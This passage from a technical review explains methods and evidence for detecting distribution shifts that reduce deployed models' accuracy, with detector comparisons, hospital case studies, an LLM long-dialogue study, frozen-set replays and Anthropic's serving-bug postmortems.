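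The ideal version can also miss harmful shifts. If accurate models disagree with the deployed one at least as much on the original data as on the live data, the chance of detecting a harmful shift stays close to the false-alarm rate, no matter how many inputs arrive. Nguyen and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by training a more accurate model in the first place.

### Detection rates for D3M and Detectron

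Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. A heart disease model trained on patient data from Cleveland and Hungary was given data from Switzerland and Long Beach. A model trained on CIFAR-10 was given CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new photographs collected to match the original as closely as possible. A model trained to find cancer in tissue images from three hospitals was given images from another hospital, all from the Camelyon17 dataset. The table shows detection power by window size at a 10% false-alarm rate. Results for the two largest window sizes are for D3M only.

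| Data and method | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Heart disease, Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10.1, D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1, Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% | – | – |
| Camelyon17, D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Camelyon17, Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% | – | – |

Detectron had the higher detection power in six of the nine direct comparisons. D3M's results also varied a lot between training runs. With 50 heart patients, its average power was 69% with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

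Two choices make D3M's figures optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well D3M detected the harmful shifts with them, which an operator can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on unshifted data, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs. An operator could apply the same check before launch, but might have to train the model several times to pass it.

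These three datasets contain no harmless shifts, so they can't show whether either method ignores such shifts. A method that detects any shift, harmful or not, can do well on these datasets. A domain classifier, which only learns to tell old inputs from new ones, detected the shift in 98% of windows of 50 heart patients, more than D3M or Detectron. It detected the shift in 4% of windows on CIFAR-10.1, where the new photographs look much like the old ones.

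A fourth dataset, with records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, does include a mostly harmless shift. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed on patients admitted in later half-years, up to the end of 2021. With windows of 200 patients and a 5% target, D3M had a low false-alarm rate on these later patients compared with the other methods.

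The researchers created a harmful shift by training a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and replacing some or all of the test patients with people over 85. Performance fell as the share of older patients grew, and every method detected the change. The test was easy because the death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one, and simply checking patients' ages would also have revealed the shift.

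### Testing the error rate against a tolerance

If some labels do arrive, the operator can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper confidence bound U on the average loss in the calibration data. As live labels come in, they also update a lower confidence bound Lₜ on the average live loss. The alarm goes off when

Lₜ > U + ε,

where ε is the tolerance. The lower bound is anytime-valid, so the chance of ever raising an alarm without a harmful shift is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. The guarantee covers harmless shifts as well as the absence of any shift, and puts no restriction on how the inputs or answers change.

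This method leaves a margin within which harm goes undetected. If the insurer finds 30 errors in 1,000 labelled calibration documents, the 95% upper bound on its original error rate is about 4%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the alarm goes off only when the lower bound on the live error rate passes 6%. A true error rate of 5.5% is harmful by the insurer's definition but would almost never trigger the alarm. With 10,000 calibration documents and the same error rate, the alarm threshold falls to about 5.3%.

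Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digits was consistently harmful, though it arguably bothers human readers least. In a test on photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another sequential test to the same problem and shows that the expected detection delay shrinks as the rise in loss grows.

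These tests can use delayed labels, but that delays the alarm too. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimated ones and calibrates the alarm threshold to allow for mistakes in the estimates. In experiments on real datasets, this controlled false alarms even though the error estimates were imperfect. But the impossibility result still applies, so the method relies on the assumption that errors it could predict before the shift remain predictable afterward.

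Zhang and colleagues describe a related method by Schirmer and colleagues that has an explicit assumption. For a classifier, the monitor flags answers that look wrong, for example because confidence is low. The true error rate is the share of answers flagged, minus the share flagged by mistake, plus the share that are wrong but not flagged. The method assumes that the share flagged by mistake on live data is at most the share flagged by mistake on calibration data plus the share of live answers that are wrong but not flagged. The live error rate is then at least the share of live answers flagged minus the share flagged by mistake on calibration data.

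If the monitor flags 10% of the insurer's documents, and it flagged 2% by mistake at calibration, the lower bound is 8%. But suppose most of the flagged documents are photographs that the classifier reads correctly with low confidence. If the monitor now flags 9% of all documents by mistake and misses errors in another 1%, the assumption fails, and the true error rate is only 2%. Confident errors easily satisfy the assumption, but the monitor doesn't flag them, so the bound stays low and no alarm goes off.

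### Correcting synthetic labels with real ones

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, combines a few real labels with many synthetic ones. A second model labels every live input, and people label a small random sample. The estimated error rate is

(synthetic error rate on unlabelled inputs) + (true error rate on labelled inputs) − (synthetic error rate on labelled inputs).

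The synthetic error rate is how often the deployed model's answer differs from the second model's label. Suppose it is 8% on the unlabelled documents and 5% on the labelled ones, where the true error rate is 6%. The estimated true error rate on the unlabelled documents is then 8% + (6% − 5%) = 9%.

If the labelled documents are a random sample of the live ones, the second model's mistakes affect both synthetic rates equally on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if that model is poor. The insurer's clerks already label some documents, but only those on which the classifier abstained, so their labels don't meet this condition.

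The benefit of the synthetic labels depends on how well synthetic errors match real ones. The method multiplies both synthetic rates by a weight, chosen from recent data, which shrinks when the second model is uninformative. With n labelled and N unlabelled inputs, and the best weight, the variance is

1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)

times the variance from the labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and synthetic errors. With 15 unlabelled inputs for each labelled one, a correlation of 0.5 makes each label worth about 1.3 labels, and a correlation of 0.8 makes it worth 2.5. The gain in detection speed is smaller, because the corrected estimate can range more widely than a plain error rate, and the confidence bound has to allow for that.

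Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open language model from 2024, using questions from five benchmarks. Each step brought 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled questions. From step 200, they added harder questions that a larger model had answered wrongly. The average error rate since the start passed the tolerated level at step 280. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm around step 500, and monitoring with the real labels alone did so around step 530.

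This therefore saved about 30 labels, but the alarm still came 220 steps, or about 3,500 questions, after the harm began. Better labelling models brought the alarm sooner. On average it came at step 509 with the weakest of five models and at step 450 with the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With a fixed weight instead of one chosen from recent data, the weakest model's alarm came at step 528 on average, almost no earlier than with real labels alone.

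In runs without a harmful shift, the share that had ever raised a false alarm stayed below the 15% target at every step, consistent with the theory. But 15% is a generous allowance, and most of the other experiments allowed 25% in total, with 20% for the live bound. In the researchers' simplified formula, the delay is proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is the error probability allowed for the live bound, so reducing δ from 20% to 1% would make the delay almost three times as long.

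One experiment tested Schirmer and colleagues' label-free method on photographs to which the researchers gradually added noise. The average error rate passed the limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at around step 760, and monitoring with labels alone did so at around step 800. The label-free method raised no alarm during the experiment.

An operator without a second model can use the deployed model's own confidence scores. The model's answers alone would be useless as synthetic labels, because they would always match its predictions. Zhang and colleagues instead measured the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, which raised the alarm at around step 760, compared with 790 for labels alone.

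### What a small stream of labels buys

A confidence-based accuracy estimate from one day's 2,000 documents has a sampling error of about half a percentage point but an unknown bias, whereas labeling 100 randomly chosen documents gives an unbiased estimate with a sampling error of about two points. On new subgroups of animals, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 11.4 points, which is no better than an operator could expect from labeling a dozen randomly chosen examples. On ImageNet its error was 0.8 points, and matching that would take about 2,100 labels if the model's error rate were 30%.

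Suppose the insurer's clerks check a random sample of the answered documents each day, at €2 per document. With a threshold that guarantees an average of at least a year between false alarms, a CUSUM on the errors they find would have roughly these detection delays.

| Labels | Extra cost per day | Delay, error rate rises from 3% to 9% | Delay, error rate rises from 3% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random documents a day | €40 | 11 days | 77 days |
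| 100 random documents a day | €200 | 3 days | 18 days |
| All answered documents, after six weeks | €0 | 42 days | 43 days |

With 20 labels a day, the insurer can detect a large loss of accuracy a month sooner than with the final labels. Detecting the smaller loss at that rate takes longer than waiting for the claims to close, and the insurer needs about 100 labels a day to detect it early enough to be useful. Synthetic labels could reduce these delays somewhat.

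The random sample works for concept shift as well as covariate and label shift, and no label-free method works for all three. But it relies on the clerks' judgement. If they haven't heard that a signed estimate now counts as an invoice, they will approve the classifier's mistakes. Checking only unusual-looking documents would also bias the accuracy estimate, unless the insurer knew each document's chance of selection and weighted the results accordingly.

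For some tasks, nobody can supply the label early. A lender can pay an expert to review a loan application, but the expert can only predict whether the borrower will repay. Until the outcome is known, the lender has to rely on an assumption about the shift to judge the model's accuracy.

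## Evidence on how early and how reliably the signals warn

To show that a signal warns of lost accuracy, a study has to record the signal and the accuracy over the same period, and report how often the signal raises an alarm when accuracy has not dropped. Few studies of real systems do both. Much of the available evidence comes from hospitals, because they keep records for years and COVID-19 caused a large shift with a known starting date.

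### Chest X-rays before and after COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between January 2016 and December 2020. A classifier scored each image for 14 conditions. The researchers compared older and newer images using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel test for embeddings. They ran it on 512-number embeddings from an autoencoder, on the classifier's 14 outputs (a form of black-box shift detection), and on both together.

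For COVID-19, each test compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between them. When the pandemic reduced the number of patients, the researchers lengthened a period until it held 500 images. The combined test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks images with a condition above images without it, hardly changed.

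The design causes some of the delay. A shift that begins halfway through a 30-day period affects only half of the images, which makes MMD² a quarter of its full size.

The researchers also shifted the mix of patients by drawing two samples of 4,000 images and replacing part of the second with images from a single patient group. The combined test detected the change when images from patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample. For patients over 65, and for inpatients, the replaced share had to reach 30% before the test detected it.

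Part of this difference comes from the groups' starting shares of the population. Patients aged 18 to 35 make up 6%, so replacing 5% of the sample with them raises their share by 4.7 percentage points, to 10.7%. Patients over 65 already make up 62%, so replacing 30% of the sample raises their share by 11.4 points, to 73.4%. The second increase is only 2.4 times the first, although six times as much of the sample is replaced. But by the same arithmetic, extra outpatients, at 19% of the population, should be easier to detect than extra inpatients, at 57%, and the tests detected extra inpatients more easily. Kore and colleagues say the cause is unclear. They warn that a monitor with uneven sensitivity may miss shifts that affect particular groups of patients.

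Detection depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers increased the share of men, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images per sample. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once 40% of the sample had been replaced with images of men. If half of the patients are normally men, that raises their share from 50% to 70%. A test on the sex recorded in each patient's file would have an 80% chance of detecting such a change with fewer than 100 patients per sample. The hospital group's dataset contains about 4,000 images a month, so even there, collecting a sample of 4,000 takes about a month.

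The COVID-19 test succeeded with only 500 images per sample, which suggests that the pandemic changed the images far more than a large increase in male patients did.

### Whether a drift alarm is false when accuracy holds

Kore and colleagues argue that a drift alarm should trigger a new evaluation of the model. Labeling X-rays is expensive, so a hospital could save money by doing it only after an alarm.

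An alarm can also show that an existing evaluation is out of date. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are men, and it checks the model's answers for 90 men and 10 women each month. If the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the measured error rate is 9.2%. If women then become 90% of patients and the hospital keeps checking the same numbers of men and women, the measured rate stays at 9.2% while the true rate rises to 18.8%. Kore and colleagues give a similar example. A fresh random sample each month would avoid the problem, but a hospital with fixed quotas needs some way to learn that they no longer match its patients.

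Labels that software extracts from radiologists' reports can also become less accurate when the patients change. Kore and colleagues computed AUROC from such labels, so their finding that it stayed stable during COVID-19 is reliable only if the extraction stayed accurate.

On the opposing view, these alarms are false if the operator cares about accuracy. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026), a review, notes that a large covariate shift can be harmless or harmful depending on how it lies relative to the model's decision boundary. The COVID-19 alarms were false by Podkopaev and Ramdas's definition if the loss that matters is a fall in AUROC.

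The harm from such an alarm depends on how the hospital responds. If it had labelled a few hundred X-rays, it would have paid for the labels and learned that the classifier still ranked images about as well as before. Taking the classifier offline instead would have deprived it of a working tool.

However, a stable AUROC doesn't rule out harm, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes research on seven models that predicted kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. If a classifier started giving every image a slightly higher score, its AUROC would stay the same, but more of the healthy patients would pass a fixed threshold for follow-up.

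Kore and colleagues checked other measures for their artificial shifts, including precision, recall and the Brier score, which penalises inaccurate probabilities. When they changed the mix of hospital sites, the averages over all conditions moved by less than 3%. Scores for individual conditions moved more but were also noisy. A hospital that watches only the average could therefore miss a decline in performance on one condition, but watching all 14 separately would cause more false alarms.

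### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

Many hospital models raise an alert when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. The share of patients with an alert responds to shift in the same way as an abstention rate, because both are the share of scores on one side of a fixed threshold.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used system that warns of life-threatening reactions to infection. They aligned the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case and averaged the figures over each week.

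| Days since first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 to −1 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 to 34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
| 35 to 41 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

The share would have given an earlier alarm than the number of alerts. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%, and the number of alerts between 863 and 983 a day. The share left its normal range in the second week of the pandemic. The number of alerts stayed normal that week because the hospitals had fewer patients, and left its range a week later.

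The University of Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, when nurses reported that there were too many. An alarm on the weekly share could have gone off one to two weeks before the pause. This comparison favours the monitor because it pools 24 hospitals, and the share would vary more from week to week at a single hospital. Wong and colleagues also found that the change was much less uniform among smaller hospitals.

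The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the rise without any fault in the model. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts from 9.4% three weeks before the first case to 14.4% three weeks after it. That increase is a little under half of the actual rise to 20.5%. The rest came from additional alerts, about 410 a day.

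Those additional alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients became critically ill. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures show that the alert rate changed quickly when the patients did, but not that the increase was a sign of more errors. Nurses still had 43% more alerts to deal with, despite having 35% fewer patients. If the stated loss includes staff workload, the shift was harmful even if every alert was correct.

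### Reports from 2025 and 2026

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) links drift more closely to accuracy. The study used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. Its monitor applied MMD to the model's outputs and needed no labels.

The monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. In both cases, the model performed worse for some groups of patients. Among patients with respiratory diseases, for example, AUROC fell by 0.12. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which helps to diagnose heart attacks. That result was correct only if the model performed as well after the switch as before.

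A comparison of the whole COVID-19 pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but a rolling 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. The longer window had evidently diluted a short change.

The experiments tested situations the researchers expected to be harmful, such as moving a model between types of hospital. The results are therefore evidence that harmful shifts can trigger the monitor, but they do not show how many of its alarms a hospital could safely ignore.

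Subasri and colleagues also simulated updating the model whenever the monitor detected a shift. They report that during the pandemic this raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. That is hard to reconcile with the model's scores of between 0.75 and 0.87 on five diagnostic groups in test data from 2019 and 2020, or with the lack of a detectable shift over the pandemic as a whole. The figure is therefore weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

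A breast-screening deployment revealed a distribution shift before the software could affect any patient's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) first evaluated a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The researchers then ran it silently on 9,266 cases at 12 sites and found a shift that required them to recalibrate its decision threshold. The first phase had followed women for 39 months to find cancers that screening had missed. A hospital that waited for such follow-up before recalibrating would have used the wrong threshold for more than three years.

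Another NHS project tested whether hospitals can run such monitors. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran old chest X-rays through two commercial AI products at two NHS trusts. Results reached a dashboard in an average of 20 seconds, and the images never left the hospitals. The researchers describe FAMOS as a possible early-warning system, but they did not measure the products' accuracy, so the results cannot show whether its alarms come before errors.

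The input monitor flagged 78 of 898 images at the first trust. About 90% of these had real quality problems, such as poor patient positioning. The flags are useful for quality control but of little use for detecting drift. The researchers set the limit just above the 90th percentile of the same images, so the monitor would flag somewhat fewer than a tenth of them whether or not anything had changed.

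A second monitor used CUSUM, a running total of evidence for a change, to check whether each product had begun to report a finding much more or less often. It used a separate chart for each finding, direction of change and product, and raised four alarms across the two products. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study, so 80 charts would produce four false alarms on average. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some of the alarms may be due to chance.

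The third signal was how often radiology staff accepted the products' answers. At the second trust, the fitted acceptance rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The products did not change, and the researchers had chosen the X-rays at random from the same collection. The staff may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Either way, a monitor that uses staff corrections to estimate a model's accuracy would have falsely shown that accuracy was improving.

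The researchers could analyse the input and output monitors at only one trust, because the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days and they extracted the second trust's data too late.

### Long dialogues that fail without warning

Language models can lose accuracy within a single conversation. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three models on 30 dialogues each, with 100 turns per dialogue. Each turn included events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and a question about the current state, such as how many crates the warehouse held. A program computed the correct answer at every turn.

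When the prompt contained the full conversation, the models answered about 60% of questions correctly over the first five turns, but about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy fell even in dialogues where the questions stayed easy. When the prompt instead contained a correct summary of the current state, accuracy on those easy dialogues stayed between 82% and 86% after turn 20.

Şenol also computed three measures that don't require correct answers. Consistency is how often three sampled answers to the same prompt agree. Stability is how similar the reasoning is across the three samples. Coherence is one minus the average probability, estimated by another model, that consecutive reasoning steps contradict each other. The table gives the averages for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data on all three measures.

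| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency fell mostly after the model had lost most of its accuracy. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. Şenol suggests that a model can adopt a wrong version of the state and then reason from it coherently and repeatably. If it records 40 crates as 14, for example, every later answer can follow correctly from 14.

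By turn 100 the prompt contained tens of thousands of tokens, compared with a few hundred for the summary. A monitor of prompt length would have responded in every dialogue, but prompts grow in any long conversation, whether or not accuracy falls. An operator would learn more by measuring accuracy at each turn in labelled test dialogues before launch.

Şenol's experiment with shorter conversations offers some evidence about abstention. It revealed each of 48 mathematics problems over four to nine turns, and the models could either answer or ask for more information. Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved 17 problems when it saw only the user's messages, but three when it also saw its own earlier replies. GPT-4o-mini's successes fell from 43 to 33. When Mistral-7B saw its own replies, it often still asked for more information at the last turn, when it had everything it needed. Counting these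 requests could have exposed the failure. Şenol also measured how much later each model attempted an answer when it saw its own replies. This delay had only a borderline relation to lost accuracy (AUROC 0.57), and the relation came entirely from Mistral-7B.

### Detectors with a controlled false-alarm rate

Şenol tested five standard detectors, including CUSUM and ADWIN, with a target of at most 5% false alarms. To count as an early warning, a signal had to raise an alarm before an accuracy monitor did, stay within the false-alarm target, and do both in more than one model. No signal met this standard.

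With the full conversation in the prompt, the detectors had no stable baseline because accuracy was already falling in the first few turns, even in the constant-difficulty dialogues meant to represent normal behaviour. In most settings, no threshold on accuracy met the false-alarm target. The other measures detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

The detectors had a better chance on the dialogues with a correct summary, because accuracy in them changed only when Şenol made the questions harder or easier. The table shows results for a CUSUM that used the first 30 turns as its baseline, with thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to the other two models.

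| Model | Changes detected from accuracy | Changes detected from coherence | Coherence gave the earlier alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 of 18 dialogues | 5 of 18 | 3 of 5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 1 of 7 |

The last column counts only dialogues in which both monitors raised an alarm. For Llama-3, the median coherence alarm came 27 turns after the accuracy alarm. The accuracy monitor raised false alarms in 3 of Llama-3's 12 stable dialogues, so its threshold had not transferred well. A different rule for coherence raised an alarm in 11 of Llama-3's 18 changing dialogues, but also in 6 of its 12 stable ones. For Gemma, the same rule raised an alarm in 16 of the 18 changing dialogues and 3 of the 12 stable ones.

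### How large a drop one conversation can reveal

Even a monitor that knows whether every answer is right needs more data than a single conversation provides. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a window of 20 turns from each of m dialogues can reveal. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the drop must be at least

(1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ₁) / √(20m),

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the values of √(p(1 − p)) for the accuracy p before and after the drop. If accuracy starts at 0.8, the smallest detectable drop is about 0.24 with one dialogue, 0.10 with six and 0.05 with 18. By the same formula, a drop of 0.02 requires about 127 dialogues.

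These figures are for a single check. If a monitor checks at each of the 67 turns from 34 to 100 and divides the 5% among them, the smallest drop it can detect is 0.38 with one dialogue, or 0.09 with 18. The formula also assumes that answers are independent. If one mistake makes the next more likely, the smallest detectable drop is even larger.

Şenol's simulations of the detectors gave similar results. With one dialogue, the detectors reached 80% detection within 33 turns only when accuracy dropped by about 0.5, whereas the scheduled changes in difficulty lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3. With 18 dialogues, they could detect a drop of 0.1. In the experimental data, a CUSUM on groups of six dialogues detected every type of scheduled change in both Llama-3 and Gemma. But each model had only two stable groups, one of which caused a false alarm. Two groups are too few to verify a 5% false-alarm rate,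 since even if neither had caused an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 78%.

The label-free measures (consistency, coherence and stability) did not reveal the collapse in the full conversations because they barely fell or moved the wrong way. Pooling more dialogues would only measure that misleading movement more precisely. The bound does not explain this failure, because the collapse was a drop of about 0.5, large enough to see in one dialogue with the correct answers and a sound baseline.

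The results may not carry over to stronger models. Şenol notes that the models tested are not the strongest available, and that even the hardest questions were too easy for a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, to be used in the experiment. All the tasks were arithmetic or state tracking with exact answers, so results may differ in open-ended conversation. Şenol devised several of the detector analyses after seeing the data.

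Şenol's experiments did not record the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities or compute semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers vary, so these promising signals remain untested. Both could fail in the same way if a model becomes confident in a wrong state. Şenol suggests asking the question again without the conversation history and comparing the answers, which would directly test whether the history had misled the model.

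### How rarely monitors face evaluation in use

In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled evaluations, and nine evaluate monitoring in a live production system.

Most of the unevaluated claims come from vendors. Of the 45 sources, 42 are grey literature, mostly the websites of monitoring tools, and some offer customer numbers or traffic volume as evidence. One vendor says its product has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, which shows how much the product is used but not how many failures it caught or how many alarms were false. The problem is worst for generative AI, where most sources make claims about production use without an evaluation.

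The review included only approaches that practitioners had developed or used, or that had evidence of real deployment. It excluded those tested only on benchmarks or simulations, so these counts do not cover all research on drift detection. The small number of live evaluations is more striking because the review covered the part of the literature closest to practice.

Existing evaluations mostly measure technical results, such as detection accuracy, drift and running speed. They rarely measure whether an alarm helped the staff who received it or changed the outcome for the organisation.

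## Tracing an alarm to its cause

Suppose the insurer's abstention rate rises from 10% to 15%. Customers may have started sending photographs, which changes the population of inputs. The scanning software may have started cropping the bottom of each page, a fault in the data pipeline (the steps that turn a document into the model's input). An engineer may have installed a new version of the classifier or changed its threshold. Or an overloaded server may be responding too late, so documents go to a clerk and the monitor counts them as abstentions.

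Each cause needs a different response. Retraining the classifier on cropped pages would waste money if the insurer could simply repair the scanning software.

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven group discussions with 37 practitioners at six organisations. Faults in the data were the dominant failure overall and came up in six of the seven discussions. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages in one of Google's largest machine-learning pipelines and found that most had little to do with machine learning. In *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon (2021) classes 30% of outages as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. Outage records include only problems that somebody noticed, so they probably underrepresent gradual changes in the population.

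### Replaying a frozen set

The insurer can store 500 documents and send them to the classifier every day alongside the live ones. If the abstention count changes on the stored documents, the classifier or the service that runs it has changed. If the count changes only on live documents, the cause is in the documents or the pipeline that prepares them.

A fixed classifier gives a document the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. If 50 of the frozen documents fall below the threshold today, the same 50 should fall below it tomorrow. The alarm on live windows triggers only at 67 abstentions because every window contains different documents. On the frozen set, even five new abstentions are clear evidence of a change.

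Language models need a statistical test, because their outputs vary even when nothing has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and requested one token in return, with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate with the other requests that the server is processing and with the machine that handles the request. The test therefore averages each token's value over repeated requests in two periods and computes

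S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

On 290 modified versions of five small open models, this test had an AUROC of 0.915. Replaying 100 multiple-choice algebra questions had an AUROC of 0.878, and the confidence intervals overlapped. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with the one-letter prompt and $332 with the algebra questions.

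Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the true number of changes is unknown.

A different response to "x" does not show that a model's answers about insurance have changed, so an operator could send "x" hourly as a cheap test and replay a frozen set of real requests after an alarm. Neither test can distinguish a new model from a change in the hardware or software that runs it. Version logs can help, but Leest and colleagues found that they were often disconnected from alerts. One practitioner said that the team tracked configuration versions but did not automatically match them to sudden shifts.

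### What a replay misses

A replay cannot reveal a fault that occurs before the point where the frozen requests enter the pipeline. If the insurer stores the text extracted from each page and sends it straight to the classifier, the replay will not detect a fault that crops pages before extraction. The insurer could also store the original image files and send them through the whole pipeline. If the results change for the files but not for the stored text, the fault lies between the two entry points. Neither replay would detect a dirty scanner, because the stored images were made when it was clean.

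A replay at 3 a.m. misses an overload at 9 a.m., and a replay of invoices misses a fault that affects only medical reports. Concept shift, such as the insurer's new rule about signed estimates, doesn't change the results on the frozen set either.

Live traffic can also affect results on the frozen set of requests. Some systems, such as Xia and Bouganis's cascades, adjust their thresholds to recent inputs, so new kinds of customers can change the answers to frozen requests. A surge of longer documents can slow every request on a shared server. A slowdown on the frozen requests is therefore weaker evidence of a serving fault than a change in their answers.

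### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a change in service that the company's usual tests did not detect. On 5 August 2025, 0.8% of requests to the language model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer prompts. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, which sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

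Two more bugs began in late August. One occasionally made models produce tokens that did not belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, and sometimes excluded the most probable next token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The number of complaints was the signal that changed. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

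Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's usual spot checks and trial releases to small groups did not stop the bugs either. Its report gives no figures for refusals, input drift or response times. The bugs did not change what users sent, so an input monitor would not have detected them.

Even a replay through the live service would have shown little in the first weeks. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching the wrong servers, there was a 45% chance that none of 100 frozen requests would have reached them. If the model normally answered 80% of test questions correctly, and the wrong servers lowered this by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 points. Detecting that fall with 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate would have taken nearly 400,000 answers. When the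 share of misrouted requests peaked at 16%, accuracy would have fallen by 3.2 points, which about 1,000 answers would have been enough to detect.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request reached a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A replay should therefore start a new conversation for each request, because otherwise the whole set may go to a single healthy server. Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they can catch routing errors.

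Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate problems from spring 2026 in products built on its models. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, a programming tool, because long delays had made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the new setting was much faster and slightly less capable. A monitor that measured only latency would have recorded an improvement, but users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent.

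On 26 March, a bug began to delete the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a frozen set of single requests would not have triggered it. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of tests, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. None of these changes affected the API, which other software uses to reach the models directly, so a frozen set sent through the API would have shown nothing. To detect such changes, the replay has to go through the same interface as users' requests.

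### Reading the signals together

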